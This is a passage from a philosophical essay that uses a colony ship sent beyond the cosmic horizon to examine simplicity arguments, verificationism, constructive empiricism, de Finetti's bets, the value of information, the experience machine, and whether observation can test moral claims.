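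But the distinction doesn't remove the need to appeal to simplicity. All the observations that support "the laws hold everywhere" fit "the laws hold wherever we can check" equally well, and only the first implies that the photon survives. Yudkowsky still needs a reason to choose the first, and his reason is that it is shorter. One of his readers couldn't see how his final position differed from his first thought, and on this point the two do seem much the same.

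Some people hope to get the same result from probability theory alone. *The Strong Occam's Razor*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong author cousin_it, reports the suggestion that longer theories are less probable because they make more claims, and two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. This argument counts against the theory that Odin created physics as we know it, because that theory adds a god to ordinary physics. It doesn't help with the photon. Saying that things beyond our reach carry on adds a claim, and so does saying that they vanish, so the safest choice is to say only that the laws hold within our reach.

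### What the measure leaves out

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought that his measure omits much of what a description needs. To predict what a patch of matter will do, a simulator needs the starting positions of its particles as well as the laws, and one reader argued that these positions are as much a part of the program as the laws. Yudkowsky already concedes in his essay that extra particles make a theory less probable if it predicts well only when someone specifies exactly where every particle started. Another reader pointed out that the description must also say where in the universe the observer is. It takes about log₂ N bits to pick out one place among N, so doubling the number of places adds one bit.

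These objections weaken the claim that extra galaxies add no bits to a theory, but they have little effect on the argument about the ship. The ship set off from home, so any theory that fits the backers' observations must already include its starting conditions. If those take m bits, the theory in which the ship flies on has n + m bits and the theory in which it vanishes has n + m + k, so the ratio is still 2^k.

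A very short program can run every possible program, a little of each at a time. Its output would include everything anyone has ever observed, along with every other possible history. This is a problem for a measure that counts only code, because such a measure seems to favor the belief that all possible universes exist. One reader answered that we should then expect a miracle in the next ten seconds, because some of those universes contain one. Someone else noted that this doesn't follow unless we know how much weight each universe gets.

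### Does "really exists" add anything?

The LessWrong author ike thinks there is no fact here to argue about. In two posts in 2020, ike argued that a belief is meaningless unless it affects what the believer expects to experience. Schlick, Carnap and Ayer never went that far. ike agrees that it would be silly to say the photon disappears. For ike, a physicist's theory is a map for making predictions. It may contain photons beyond the horizon, but adding that they "really exist" changes no prediction. ike still held this view in May 2026.

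ike also makes a good point about Solomonoff induction, which is a method for predicting observations. It averages over all the programs that fit the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. A program in which the photon survives and a program in which it vanishes contribute to the same forecast, and nothing in the method marks either as real. The factor of 2^k therefore tells us how much each program contributes to the forecast. Yudkowsky needs a further argument to treat it as the odds that the photon exists.

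*The Useful Idea of Truth* argues that our beliefs determine what we predict, while only reality determines the results of our experiments. Since results sometimes surprise us, there must be something besides our beliefs. For ike, "reality" can be a convenient name for a set of beliefs that experience would never contradict. Realists can reply that this doesn't explain why any beliefs predict so well. Their predictive success is a strong reason to believe in a world that produces our experiences, but a photon beyond the horizon no longer produces any, so this reason does not by itself support believing in the photon.

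ike's other argument, in *The Short Case for Verificationism*, starts from the hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe of its own, which cosmologists call the level IV multiverse. It has three premises:

1. The level IV multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
3. If we are in it, we exist both in universes where a given claim about what our world contains is true and in universes where it is false, so the claim is meaningless.

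ike concludes that we cannot know that claims about what exists in our world are meaningful. Since ike regards talk of universes existing as meaningless too, the argument is meant to turn the realist's own terms against realism.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is weak. As one reader pointed out, it is only that nobody can know verificationism is false. The argument also relies on a very strict standard of knowledge, under which people don't know something if they could possibly be wrong about it. When another reader objected that an improbable multiverse shouldn't matter so much, ike answered that the argument does not depend on probability. That is true, but the backers' decision does depend on it. If they think there is a 1% chance that their question about the ship has no answer, they still think there is a 99% chance that it has one.

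The third premise is the most doubtful. It assumes that a person with exact copies in many universes is in all of those universes at once, but she might be in just one of them without knowing which. "There is a ship beyond the horizon" would then be like "it is raining here", said by a traveller who doesn't know what town she is in. The claim about the ship would have a meaning even if the person making it couldn't tell whether it was true. When a reader defended a view like this, ike replied that it was basically just the negation of the third premise. So the argument gives people who hold that view no reason to give it up.

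### ike's trouble with altruism

ike admits that the colony ship raises a tough question. If it is meaningless to say that other people exist, it is hard to see how helping them could be good. ike's answer is that the same problem arises for helping a neighbour, since nobody can observe a neighbour's inner experience either. ike expects ordinary altruism to survive somehow, and expects the colony to be no harder a case. ike adds that altruism is hard to justify on any view.

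The comparison with the neighbour doesn't work, because helping a neighbour changes what the helper can expect to see. She will probably see him smile, or hear him stop complaining about his back. Altruism based only on such expectations might look fairly normal towards people nearby, but it would give the backers no reason to prefer a sound ship to one that will fail just after they lose contact with it. Realists also find it hard to say why anyone should care about strangers, but they do at least believe that the strangers exist.

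ike could let people care about what their map contains, and does say that utility functions should be allowed to range broadly. But the backers have two maps that make the same predictions, one with settlers beyond the horizon and one without. If they care about the settlers, they have to decide how much weight to give each map, and that looks very much like deciding how likely it is that the settlers exist.

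*The Strong Occam's Razor* describes a button that starts a sealed torture box and sends it past the horizon. In a rival theory of physics, the victim vanishes unharmed as soon as the box closes. Anyone who still refuses to press the button seems to think that the rival theory is less likely. The paper rightly calls this argument confused, because it draws a conclusion about physics from a moral reaction. But the example does show that someone who refuses to discuss whether the victim exists must still decide whether to press the button.

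### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes a position between Yudkowsky's and ike's. He set out his constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains how it differs from logical positivism. Van Fraassen takes "there are electrons" literally, as a claim that is either true or false. But he holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are true. A scientist who accepts a theory believes it is empirically adequate and commits herself to working with it, but she can suspend judgement about whether electrons exist.

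A constructive empiricist can suspend judgement about Yudkowsky's photon and still believe in the colony. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if people would observe it with their unaided senses when it was in front of them, so the moons of Jupiter, ships and settlers all qualify, however far away they are. If the backers accept their physics as empirically adequate, they already believe what it implies about the ship after they lose contact. They need not believe in the photon, because van Fraassen treats light as something that theories postulate and nobody observes.

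The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that van Fraassen exaggerates the importance of the difference between things that are too far away to see and things that are too small. People can change where they are but not how big they are, and Churchland thought this was just an accident of human life. The horizon strengthens his objection, because people who stayed at home cannot travel to the colony, just as they cannot shrink to the size of an electron.

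### When many theories fit the same data

Physics with the vanishing rule and physics without it are an example of underdetermination, in which different theories fit the same data. Anyone can produce more examples by adding undetectable extras to a theory. Some philosophers conclude that if two theories have the same observable consequences, it is irrational to believe either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises van Fraassen's followers not to use this argument, though it seems to suit them, partly because of a point made by Gideon Rosen. To call a theory empirically adequate is to claim that it fits everything observable, past, present and future. The evidence available today doesn't favour that claim over the claim that the theory fits everything observed so far, or the reverse. If that made it irrational to believe the first claim, constructive empiricists couldn't rationally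 believe that their theories are empirically adequate.

Van Fraassen also complains that people who believe in unobservable things take on extra beliefs without any extra risk of refutation, which he calls "empty strutting and posturing". Asay and Bordner, in *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, point out that the same complaint applies to his own beliefs about observable things that nobody will ever observe. Applied consistently, it leads to manifestationalism, the view that science aims only to be right about what somebody at some time actually observes.

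Suppose that the colony ship and everyone in it vanish at the horizon. A constructive empiricist would count this as an error in physics, because the ship is observable. A manifestationalist would not, because nobody would be left to observe that the ship was missing. The manifestationalist can therefore accept all of physics without believing that the ship still exists.

In his main objection to manifestationalism, Rosen imagines an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. Only this archaeologist is allowed to excavate the last unexplored site, which he could also destroy. A real scientist would dig, but a manifestationalist seems to have a reason to destroy the site to protect his theory from counterexamples. Asay and Bordner argue that the objection fails, although they don't endorse manifestationalism.

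Van Fraassen also rejects the step Yudkowsky relies on. He regards simplicity as a practical advantage in a theory and thinks it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. Some evidence suggests that people favor simple explanations more than they should. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants chose between one disease and a pair of diseases to explain a patient's symptoms. Most chose the pair only when they learned that it was ten times as likely. But this is evidence about human intuition, which Yudkowsky's measure is supposed to replace.

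Results about machine learning don't settle the matter either. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend learning methods that favour simple hypotheses against the charge that methods favouring complex ones would do equally well. But they describe these methods as a practical basis for algorithms, not as a proof that Occam's razor leads to the truth. In any case, success at predicting new data can't show which of two theories is right about a place we will never get data from.

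Without simplicity, van Fraassen has no argument that the ship is more likely to fly on than to vanish. He doesn't think he needs one, because he counts any consistent set of beliefs as rational. The backers may believe in the ship, but they can't call someone irrational for thinking it vanishes if that person's beliefs are consistent. According to Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, van Fraassen stopped trying in the early 2000s to prove even his own position superior to realism, and now defends it only as one coherent option among several.

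### How much error to risk

Even if several positions are coherent, the backers still have to choose one. Pils (2025), in *Meta-Stance Choice in the Scientific Realism Debate*, suggests that realists and empiricists disagree about how to balance two goals that William James described, believing truths and avoiding errors. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing, and someone who cared only about believing truths would believe far too much. Realists accept more risk of error than empiricists do in order to believe more truths about unobservable things.

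Pils supports this with a thought experiment about a world in which people could find out about electrons as easily as they find out about chairs. Hardly anyone there would refuse on principle to form beliefs about electrons. So people in our world must be attracted to empiricism because they are more likely to be wrong about things they can't observe, not because they lack interest in them. The same seems true of the horizon, since a backer with a perfect telescope would have no reason to ignore what she saw through it.

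He also denies that a theory's power to explain things is in itself a reason to believe it. If all the evidence made it slightly more likely than not that neutrinos from the sun did not exist, we could not justify believing in them because they would explain a great deal. Explanatory power matters only if it is a sign of truth. The same must hold for short descriptions, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether shortness is a sign of truth even where nobody can check.

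Pils's approach is attractive partly because it gives evidence a role in the dispute. If the history of science shows that theories about unobservable things have often been wrong, even people who are fairly tolerant of risk should become more cautious. He concedes that realists and empiricists may read that history differently. No such record will ever exist for the region beyond the horizon, because nobody at home will find out how often beliefs about it were wrong.

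Pils treats how much risk to accept as a practical or ethical question that the theory of knowledge cannot answer. This fits the backers' case, because their decision is practical. They can suspend judgement about whether the ship will go on existing past the horizon, but they still have to choose between launching it and keeping the money. By their own figures, launching is better if they think the ship is at least 70% likely to go on existing. A backer who declines to give any probability cannot tell whether that condition is met.

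## Is it rational to want an outcome you will never learn about?

Nothing in the standard theory of rational choice makes it irrational for a backer to want the ship to found a happy colony, even though she will never find out whether it did. She may still wonder whether this desire makes sense, even if she is fairly confident that the ship will succeed.

### Outcomes and the experience of them

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) builds that theory from states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, for all the agent knows. A consequence is something she cares about, such as a thriving colony. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) writes it as a function f: S → C. For example, launching leads to a thriving colony in some states and to a dead crew in others.

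Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between acts obey certain axioms chooses as if she gave each event a probability and each consequence a utility, and then picked the act with the highest expected utility. The utility belongs to the consequence. Whether she later hears about it is a further fact, which she may include in the consequence or leave out. Three backers might fill in the numbers like this:

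| Consequence | First backer | Second backer | Third backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colony thrives, news arrives | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Colony thrives, no news | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Crew perishes, no news | −20 | −20 | 0 |

All three can satisfy Savage's axioms. The first wants the settlers to do well, and the second wants that and would also enjoy hearing about it. The third cares only about her own experience, so if no news can reach her, she is indifferent between a sound ship and a faulty one.

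Savage's axioms don't require a consequence to happen to the person who acts, so what happens to distant settlers can count. His description of a consequence as anything that may happen to that person might suggest otherwise. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of function for outcomes and ranks those outcomes by how good the world is.

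The axioms show only that an agent can want the colony without having inconsistent preferences. Someone who wanted nothing but saucers of mud could satisfy them too, so they can't show that the colony is worth wanting.

### Bets that nobody can settle

The theory also requires the backer to have a probability for the colony's success. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that anyone can have a probability for an event that nobody can verify. He thought of a probability as a person's degree of expectation, which bets can reveal. A backer who gives the colony a 60% chance should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it thrives. If she would also pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it doesn't, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever happens. De Finetti called prices that allow a sure loss incoherent, and he proved that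 prices are coherent exactly when they follow the rules of probability.

But nobody will ever settle a bet on the colony. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) explains that de Finetti restricted probabilities to observable events because people can evaluate a bet only if its outcome is observable. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, points out that if nobody settles the bets, nobody loses anything, so there is no way to tell coherent expectations from incoherent ones. De Finetti later preferred to penalise forecasts by the square of their error. The penalty for a forecast of 60% would be 0.16 if the colony thrives and 0.36 if it doesn't, but the backer would never learn which penalty applied.

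Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, consider the claim that a certain number of raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter. Nobody will ever find out whether this is true, so a ticket on it never pays, and a backer who has to pay for her ticket in advance is certain to lose the price. They prove that the only coherent price is therefore 0. By the same reasoning, a ticket on the denial is also worth 0. But either the claim or its denial is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The price of such a ticket therefore can't measure how likely anyone thinks the claim is.

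Preferences are hard to measure for the same reason. The backers valued the launch at 52 because they gave a thriving colony a 60% chance and a utility of 100. Someone who gave it a 30% chance and a utility of 220 would get 52 as well:

0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × (−20) = 52.

An observer who watches both of them launch cannot tell them apart. With ordinary events, the observer could offer them bets for money to find out what they believe, and then work out what they value.

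These difficulties make the backers' attitudes hard to measure, but they don't show that the backers have none. Berkovitz argues that de Finetti himself saw betting as a way to measure opinions that already exist. For example, de Finetti worried that people might misstate their opinions to outwit a bookmaker, which they could do only if the bet didn't create those opinions.

On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti ignored unverifiable events because he saw probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty, and expectations about such events have no value as instruments. That seems wrong about the colony, since the backers use their 60% estimate to decide whether to launch, and a bad estimate can kill the crew even if nobody at home hears of it. De Finetti may not have disagreed, because he thought that verifiability comes in degrees and, according to Berkovitz, accepted highly idealised kinds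 of it. The settlers' own knowledge of the outcome might well count as verification.

*Probably a discovery* (2011) offers another reply, which is to treat the bets as hypothetical. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave odds of 11,000 to 1 on his estimate of Saturn's mass. Nobody was likely to settle the bet in his lifetime, but his readers could still tell from the odds how confident he was.

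A bet can even pay off where the bettor will never see it. Suppose there is another settlement near the colony's destination, and its people will see how the colony fares. A backer can send them a sealed gift that they may open on one of two conditions, either that the colony thrives or that a wheel spin with a 60% chance of winning succeeds. If she doesn't mind which condition applies, she thinks the colony has a 60% chance of thriving. This works only if she cares whether strangers she will never hear from get a gift, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that such preferences make sense. It also can't measure her beliefs about what would have happened without the launch, because nobody anywhere can find that out.

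### What feedback is worth

Even if success can matter to an agent who never sees it, by not seeing it she loses information that could improve her decisions. The British statistician I. J. Good showed in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information is worth having for this reason.

Suppose that the backers have two designs for the ship. One will work and the other will kill the crew, and the backers think each is equally likely to be the right one. Without further information, they can only guess, and a launch is worth

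0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20) = 40.

Now someone offers them a test that names the right design 80% of the time. If they read the result before the launch and build the design it names, their chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the launch is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) = 76.

The test is worth 36 to them, so they should be willing to give up anything less than that to get it. If they read the same result after their last decision, the test is worth nothing, because the chance of success stays at 0.5. They will know more about whether the crew survived without having made the crew any safer.

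Even early information is worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose the backers were already 90% sure of the first design. If the test named the second, they would still think that the first was right with a probability of

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69,

and would build it anyway.

Good argues that an agent who gets free information can always ignore it, so she expects to do at least as well as without it, and better if at least one possible result would change her choice. The argument assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly, that getting the information does not change the facts, and that she cares about the outcome and not about the pleasure or pain of knowing it. Niehaus's donor does not meet the last condition because he enjoys believing that the child he sponsors is doing well, so it can be rational for him to avoid the facts.

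A report from the colony would reach the backers after their last decision about this ship, so its absence takes nothing away from the 52. They might still want one if they planned to launch a second ship, since they could use a report on the first to choose a design. An agent can do without feedback on the result if it acts only once, but if it makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, it loses a chance to improve each time feedback fails to arrive.

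### The experience machine

Savage's third backer cared only about her own experience. Her preferences are consistent, and some philosophers think she is right about what makes her own life go well. According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick opposed this view by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in. If they would refuse, they seem to care about something besides how their lives feel.

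Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the original story to 79 people, and only 16% said they would plug in. But the others may have had other reasons for refusing. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) suspected status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, and reversed the story. Students, 24 for each version, imagined learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. 87% chose to stay if leaving meant waking up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% chose to stay if it meant waking up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

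*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) explains a flaw in the reversal. If people prefer to keep what they have, the new story pushes them towards the machine just as the old one pushed them towards reality. Weijers tried to avoid both effects by asking 82 people what would be best for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Of these people, 54.5% chose the machine. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers broke down the rise of about 40 percentage points in the share choosing the machine. Removing the status quo added 12 points, choosing for a stranger another 12, and removing distracting details 16. Status quo bias therefore explains less than a third of the rise.

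Rowland noticed that the stranger would also have much more pleasure in the machine. People may value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure, which would also explain why so many of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison. Rowland therefore made both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises this study severely because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. This omission matters less because Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that participants gave up no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who valued it very little would have chosen it. Together, the two studies suggest that most people value contact with reality, but that about half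 would give it up for a much more enjoyable life.

People may miss other people in the machine more than they miss reality. Weijers later asked 140 people whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. When 101 others read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, 68% said yes. The Internet Encyclopedia describes an experiment by Hindriks and Douven that replaced the machine with a pill, which changes how people feel but leaves their contact with the world intact. The share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.

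None of this decides whether the backers' goal makes sense. Weijers and Rowland told participants to ignore effects on family, friends and society and say only what would be best for the person choosing, but the backers are not launching the ship for their own good. Even a hedonist can want the colony to thrive, because the settlers' pleasure is as real as anyone else's. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that ordinary judgements about whether someone is happy, doing well or living a good life depend far more on the person's state of mind than on external conditions. The backers can accept this and still launch, because they want the settlers to have good states of mind.

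The answers that researchers set aside may be more relevant. Some of Weijers's participants refused to plug in because they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in another study said, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." These people weren't following the instructions, so their answers reveal little about well-being. But they suggest that people want things for others that can't be replaced by the experience of having achieved them.

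### After death and inside a sealed box

The most familiar example of wanting something one will never see is caring about what happens after one's death. Suppose a dying mother has savings to leave to her children and must choose between two outcomes. In one, the money is safe, but she believes it was stolen. In the other, a thief takes it, but she believes it is safe. She will forget making the choice. If she cared only about how she felt, she would choose to lose the money and believe it was safe. Many parents would choose to have the money reach their children.

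Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, nothing that happens after the mother's death can be good or bad for her, but that is no objection to her wish, which wasn't about her own good. Derek Parfit made a similar distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit thought it implausible that this makes his own life go better, but that doesn't mean he was foolish to want it.

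Epicurus's argument applies more strongly to wishes about oneself than to wishes about other people. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished writings after his death, and Brod published them instead. If nothing can harm the dead, it is hard to say whom Brod's decision harmed. Some philosophers say it harmed the living Kafka, who had an interest in what would become of his work. Others think it harmed nobody. The mother doesn't need to settle this dispute, because her children will be worse off if a thief takes the money.

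In the case of the sealed box, no evidence of the fifty years of torture survives for anyone to find. Suppose someone offers an agent $100 to start the torture machine and promises to erase her memory of the deal. She will never feel guilty, and nobody will blame her. Nearly everyone would say she should refuse, even though she should take the money if only her own later experience mattered.

The box also shows why treating the price of a bet as a belief is a mistake. Once the evidence is gone, a ticket on "someone suffered in the box" and a ticket on the opposite are both worth nothing. An agent who took those prices for her beliefs would give the torture no weight when she considered the $100.

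The obvious reason not to start the box is that fifty years of torture would be terrible for the victim, whether or not anyone finds out. That reason holds even if people's reaction to the case is unreliable. It may be, because cruelty leaves traces in ordinary life and people may not really imagine that it leaves none. Many of those who refused Nozick's machine had similarly ignored parts of the story.

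### Wanting the world to be better

People who give to charity often say they want to make a difference. Greaves and colleagues argue that this is not quite the same as wanting the world to be better, and the distinction matters for goals that nobody can check.

In one example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child in danger of drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would be the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps. In another, Jon hears of a landslide. If it is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe, because then he will save more lives. Neither Jacinta's desire nor Jon's hope seems benevolent.

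Jon's hope does no damage, since he can't affect the landslide. But the same attitude can lead to worse choices when an agent is uncertain and dislikes risk. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. In the version below, the numbers show how good the world will be and how much of that is due to the agent:

| Choice | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
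|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Option B is better for the world. Each option has a one in two chance of producing 10, but otherwise B produces 22 and A only 20. An agent who dislikes risk in the difference she makes may still choose A, because it guarantees her a difference of 10. If she values a difference at its square root, for example, A is worth about 3.16 to her and B about 2.35.

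Two such agents can also defeat their common purpose. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose either a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to a tenth of a life, or a risky one. If both choose risky projects, one project is certain to save four lives and the other will save none. Two safe projects do 3.8 lives' worth of good in total, while two risky ones do 4. Yet each agent may choose the safe project to be sure of having saved someone. If they only wanted people to live, they would both take the risk and not care whose project failed.

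Greaves and colleagues claim that preferences like these are not purely benevolent, but not that it is always wrong to want to make a difference. An agent who maximises the expected difference she makes avoids the problem with risk. For the backers, launching makes an expected difference of 22 compared with spending the money at home, so they would launch on either way of thinking. A backer who insists on being sure that she personally achieved something would probably keep the money at home. This would not protect the settlers or anyone else, though she might describe it as caution.

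### Goods that feel unreal

Someone who accepts all these arguments may still find that the settlers hardly move her. People usually give most of their attention to what they can see and touch, and to the people they know. She may firmly believe that the settlers will exist and have lives as full as her own, yet think of them as little more than a number in a calculation. Her belief doesn't affect her as the sight of one hungry child would.

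People sometimes have good reason to concentrate on what is near, because they understand it better and are more likely to help. But they can easily confuse that reason with the feeling that distant things are less real. The backers can correct for this feeling by picturing the settlers in detail, as they might picture a friend who has moved abroad. They also have to be careful, because some goals are easier to picture than others without being more important. Picturing children playing beside an alien sea may help a backer care about the colony, but it isn't evidence that the ship will get there.

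## Can observation show whether a moral goal is the right one?

Even with a perfect telescope, the backers could disagree about whether the launch was worth it. Suppose one of them counts a distant stranger's happiness as fully as a neighbour's and another counts it at half, so that a thriving colony is worth 100 to one and 50 to the other. At 50, the launch is worth

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−20) = 22,

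which is less than the 30 they could get by spending the money at home. They may agree about every fact and still need to know whose number is right.

### Moral sentences as expressions of feeling

Moral claims were awkward for Ayer's verification principle, because they seem to be about the world, but no observation seems to test them. He could have made them testable by defining "right" as "approved of by most people" or "producing the most happiness". He rejected both definitions, because someone can say without contradicting herself that a popular act is wrong, or that it is sometimes wrong to do what makes people happiest. He also rejected the idea that people know moral truths by intuition, because when two people's intuitions conflict, no test can show which is correct.

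Ayer's own view, emotivism, is that moral words add no factual content to a sentence. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and adding "wrongly" is like saying so in a tone of horror. "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing, so it is neither true nor false. Ayer thought the speaker was expressing disapproval rather than reporting it, since a report would be true or false and a psychologist could check it.

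It follows that the two backers don't contradict each other when they argue about what the settlers' happiness is worth. Ayer accepted this and held that people never really dispute questions of value. When they seem to, they are arguing about facts, such as what somebody's motive was or what an act will lead to. Many moral arguments are about facts in this way. For example, one backer may oppose the launch only because she expects the settlers to be miserable. Ayer thought that agreement about the facts usually brings agreement in attitude, since people who argue have mostly had the same moral education. When it doesn't, he thought, they have no arguments left and resort to abuse.

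### A short inference

Emotivism has trouble with moral words in sentences that express no feeling. A backer might reason like this:

1. If it is wrong to ignore distant people, it is wrong to keep the money at home.
2. It is wrong to ignore distant people.
3. So it is wrong to keep the money at home.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. According to Ayer, "it is wrong to ignore distant people" expresses disapproval in line 2. But it can't express disapproval in line 1, because even someone who doesn't care about distant people could accept that line. If the words mean different things in the two lines, the inference is no better than "if she is at the bank, her feet are wet; she is at the bank, cashing a cheque; so her feet are wet".

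Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Peter Geach, who raised it in the 1960s, and Gottlob Frege, whose work he drew on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* points out that negation raises the same problem, since "eating meat is not morally wrong" doesn't seem to express any particular emotion.

Simon Blackburn suggested that line 1 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of ignoring distant people but not of keeping the money. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 then has the combination she disapproves of. Critics reply that this makes her something like a hypocrite, whereas someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion contradicts herself. Later defenders have given more elaborate answers, but these remain controversial. The outcome matters to an agent in practice, because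 people often discover that a goal is mistaken by reasoning this way from other things they value.

### The proton and the cat

If moral sentences are true or false, observation might provide evidence for them. *Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977) compares two immediate judgements. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and thinks that this is wrong.

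Harman counts both judgements as observations. Both depend on background beliefs, since nobody can see a proton in a vapour trail, or recognise a burning cat, without prior knowledge. But to explain why the physicist thought what she did, we can reasonably assume that there really was a proton. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need to assume that the children were using petrol to burn a cat and that she has a moral sense, perhaps acquired through her upbringing. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to this explanation.

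Like Carnap, Harman accepts indirect evidence, such as the evidence physicists have about the inside of black holes. The backers have indirect evidence that the colony will thrive, but they seem to have none that its thriving is worth 100.

Harman also saw a possible way to connect moral claims with observation. Researchers can get evidence for facts about the average American because those facts reduce to facts about individuals, even though they don't explain what anyone observes about a particular American. If wrongness similarly reduced to some natural property, people could gather evidence about it too.

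### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered in the 1980s that moral facts do explain what people think and do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out his test: if a fact is completely irrelevant to explaining something, that thing would have happened even without the fact. So we should ask whether the passer-by would still have thought the children's act wrong if it had not been wrong. For the act not to be wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as stroking the cat, and then she would not have thought it wrong. The wrongness of the act therefore seems relevant to explaining her thought.

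Sturgeon also gave historical examples. Slavery is ancient, but widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Sturgeon's explanation was that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

Some people's judgements fail the test. A person who hates children and assumes they are up to no good whenever they have fun would have condemned them for stroking the cat. The backers could apply the test to themselves by asking whether they would pay as much to help the same number of equally happy people in a dull suburb. If not, their fascination with space travel explains part of the 100.

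We could also read the question as keeping the act, burning a cat, exactly as it was and supposing only that it was not wrong. The passer-by would still have condemned it, as Sturgeon admits, but he replies that physics has the same problem. If a vapour trail were not a sign of a proton, a physicist who believed that it was would still "see" one. So the test gives the same result for moral and physical facts.

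Harman answered that passing the counterfactual test is not enough. He wanted a believable account of how an act's wrongness could affect anyone's thoughts, since it obviously doesn't alter the light that reaches their eyes. For example, if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, but the barometer did not cause the storm. Low pressure caused both. Perhaps the children's cruelty likewise makes the act wrong and also makes the passer-by condemn it, while the wrongness itself has no effect on the passer-by's judgment.

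Sturgeon thought this objection would rule out far too much. The temperature of water depends on the motion of its molecules, but people rightly say that a glass cracked because the water was hot. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but that does not make the dot's redness irrelevant.

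Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, argues that the test itself is faulty. The passer-by's thought was about a particular act, burning a cat for fun. If natural facts fix the moral facts, as Sturgeon assumes, that act could not have failed to be wrong, so the test depends on what she would have thought in an impossible situation. On a standard theory, any statement about what would follow from something impossible counts as true, so the test would make every necessary truth relevant to explaining everything.

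Even if Sturgeon is right, his reply doesn't help the backers much. He assumes a roughly correct moral theory and then shows that moral facts could explain things. The backer who counts strangers fully and the backer who counts them at half can each assume their own theory and show that the moral facts it describes could explain things too. A physicist with a false theory of vapour trails can expect measurements from other instruments to conflict with it sooner or later, but it is hard to think of a second instrument that could check the value of a stranger's happiness.

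### Whether explanation is the right standard

Pust thinks the mistake lies in Harman's standard of evidence. As he reconstructs it, a person is justified in believing something only if it helps to explain why she makes the judgements she does. Beliefs about which judgements she makes are exempt. But like the verification principle, this standard seems to fail its own test, because it doesn't help to explain anyone's judgements. Its defenders could restrict it to beliefs about the physical world, where it is more plausible, but then it would no longer count against moral beliefs.

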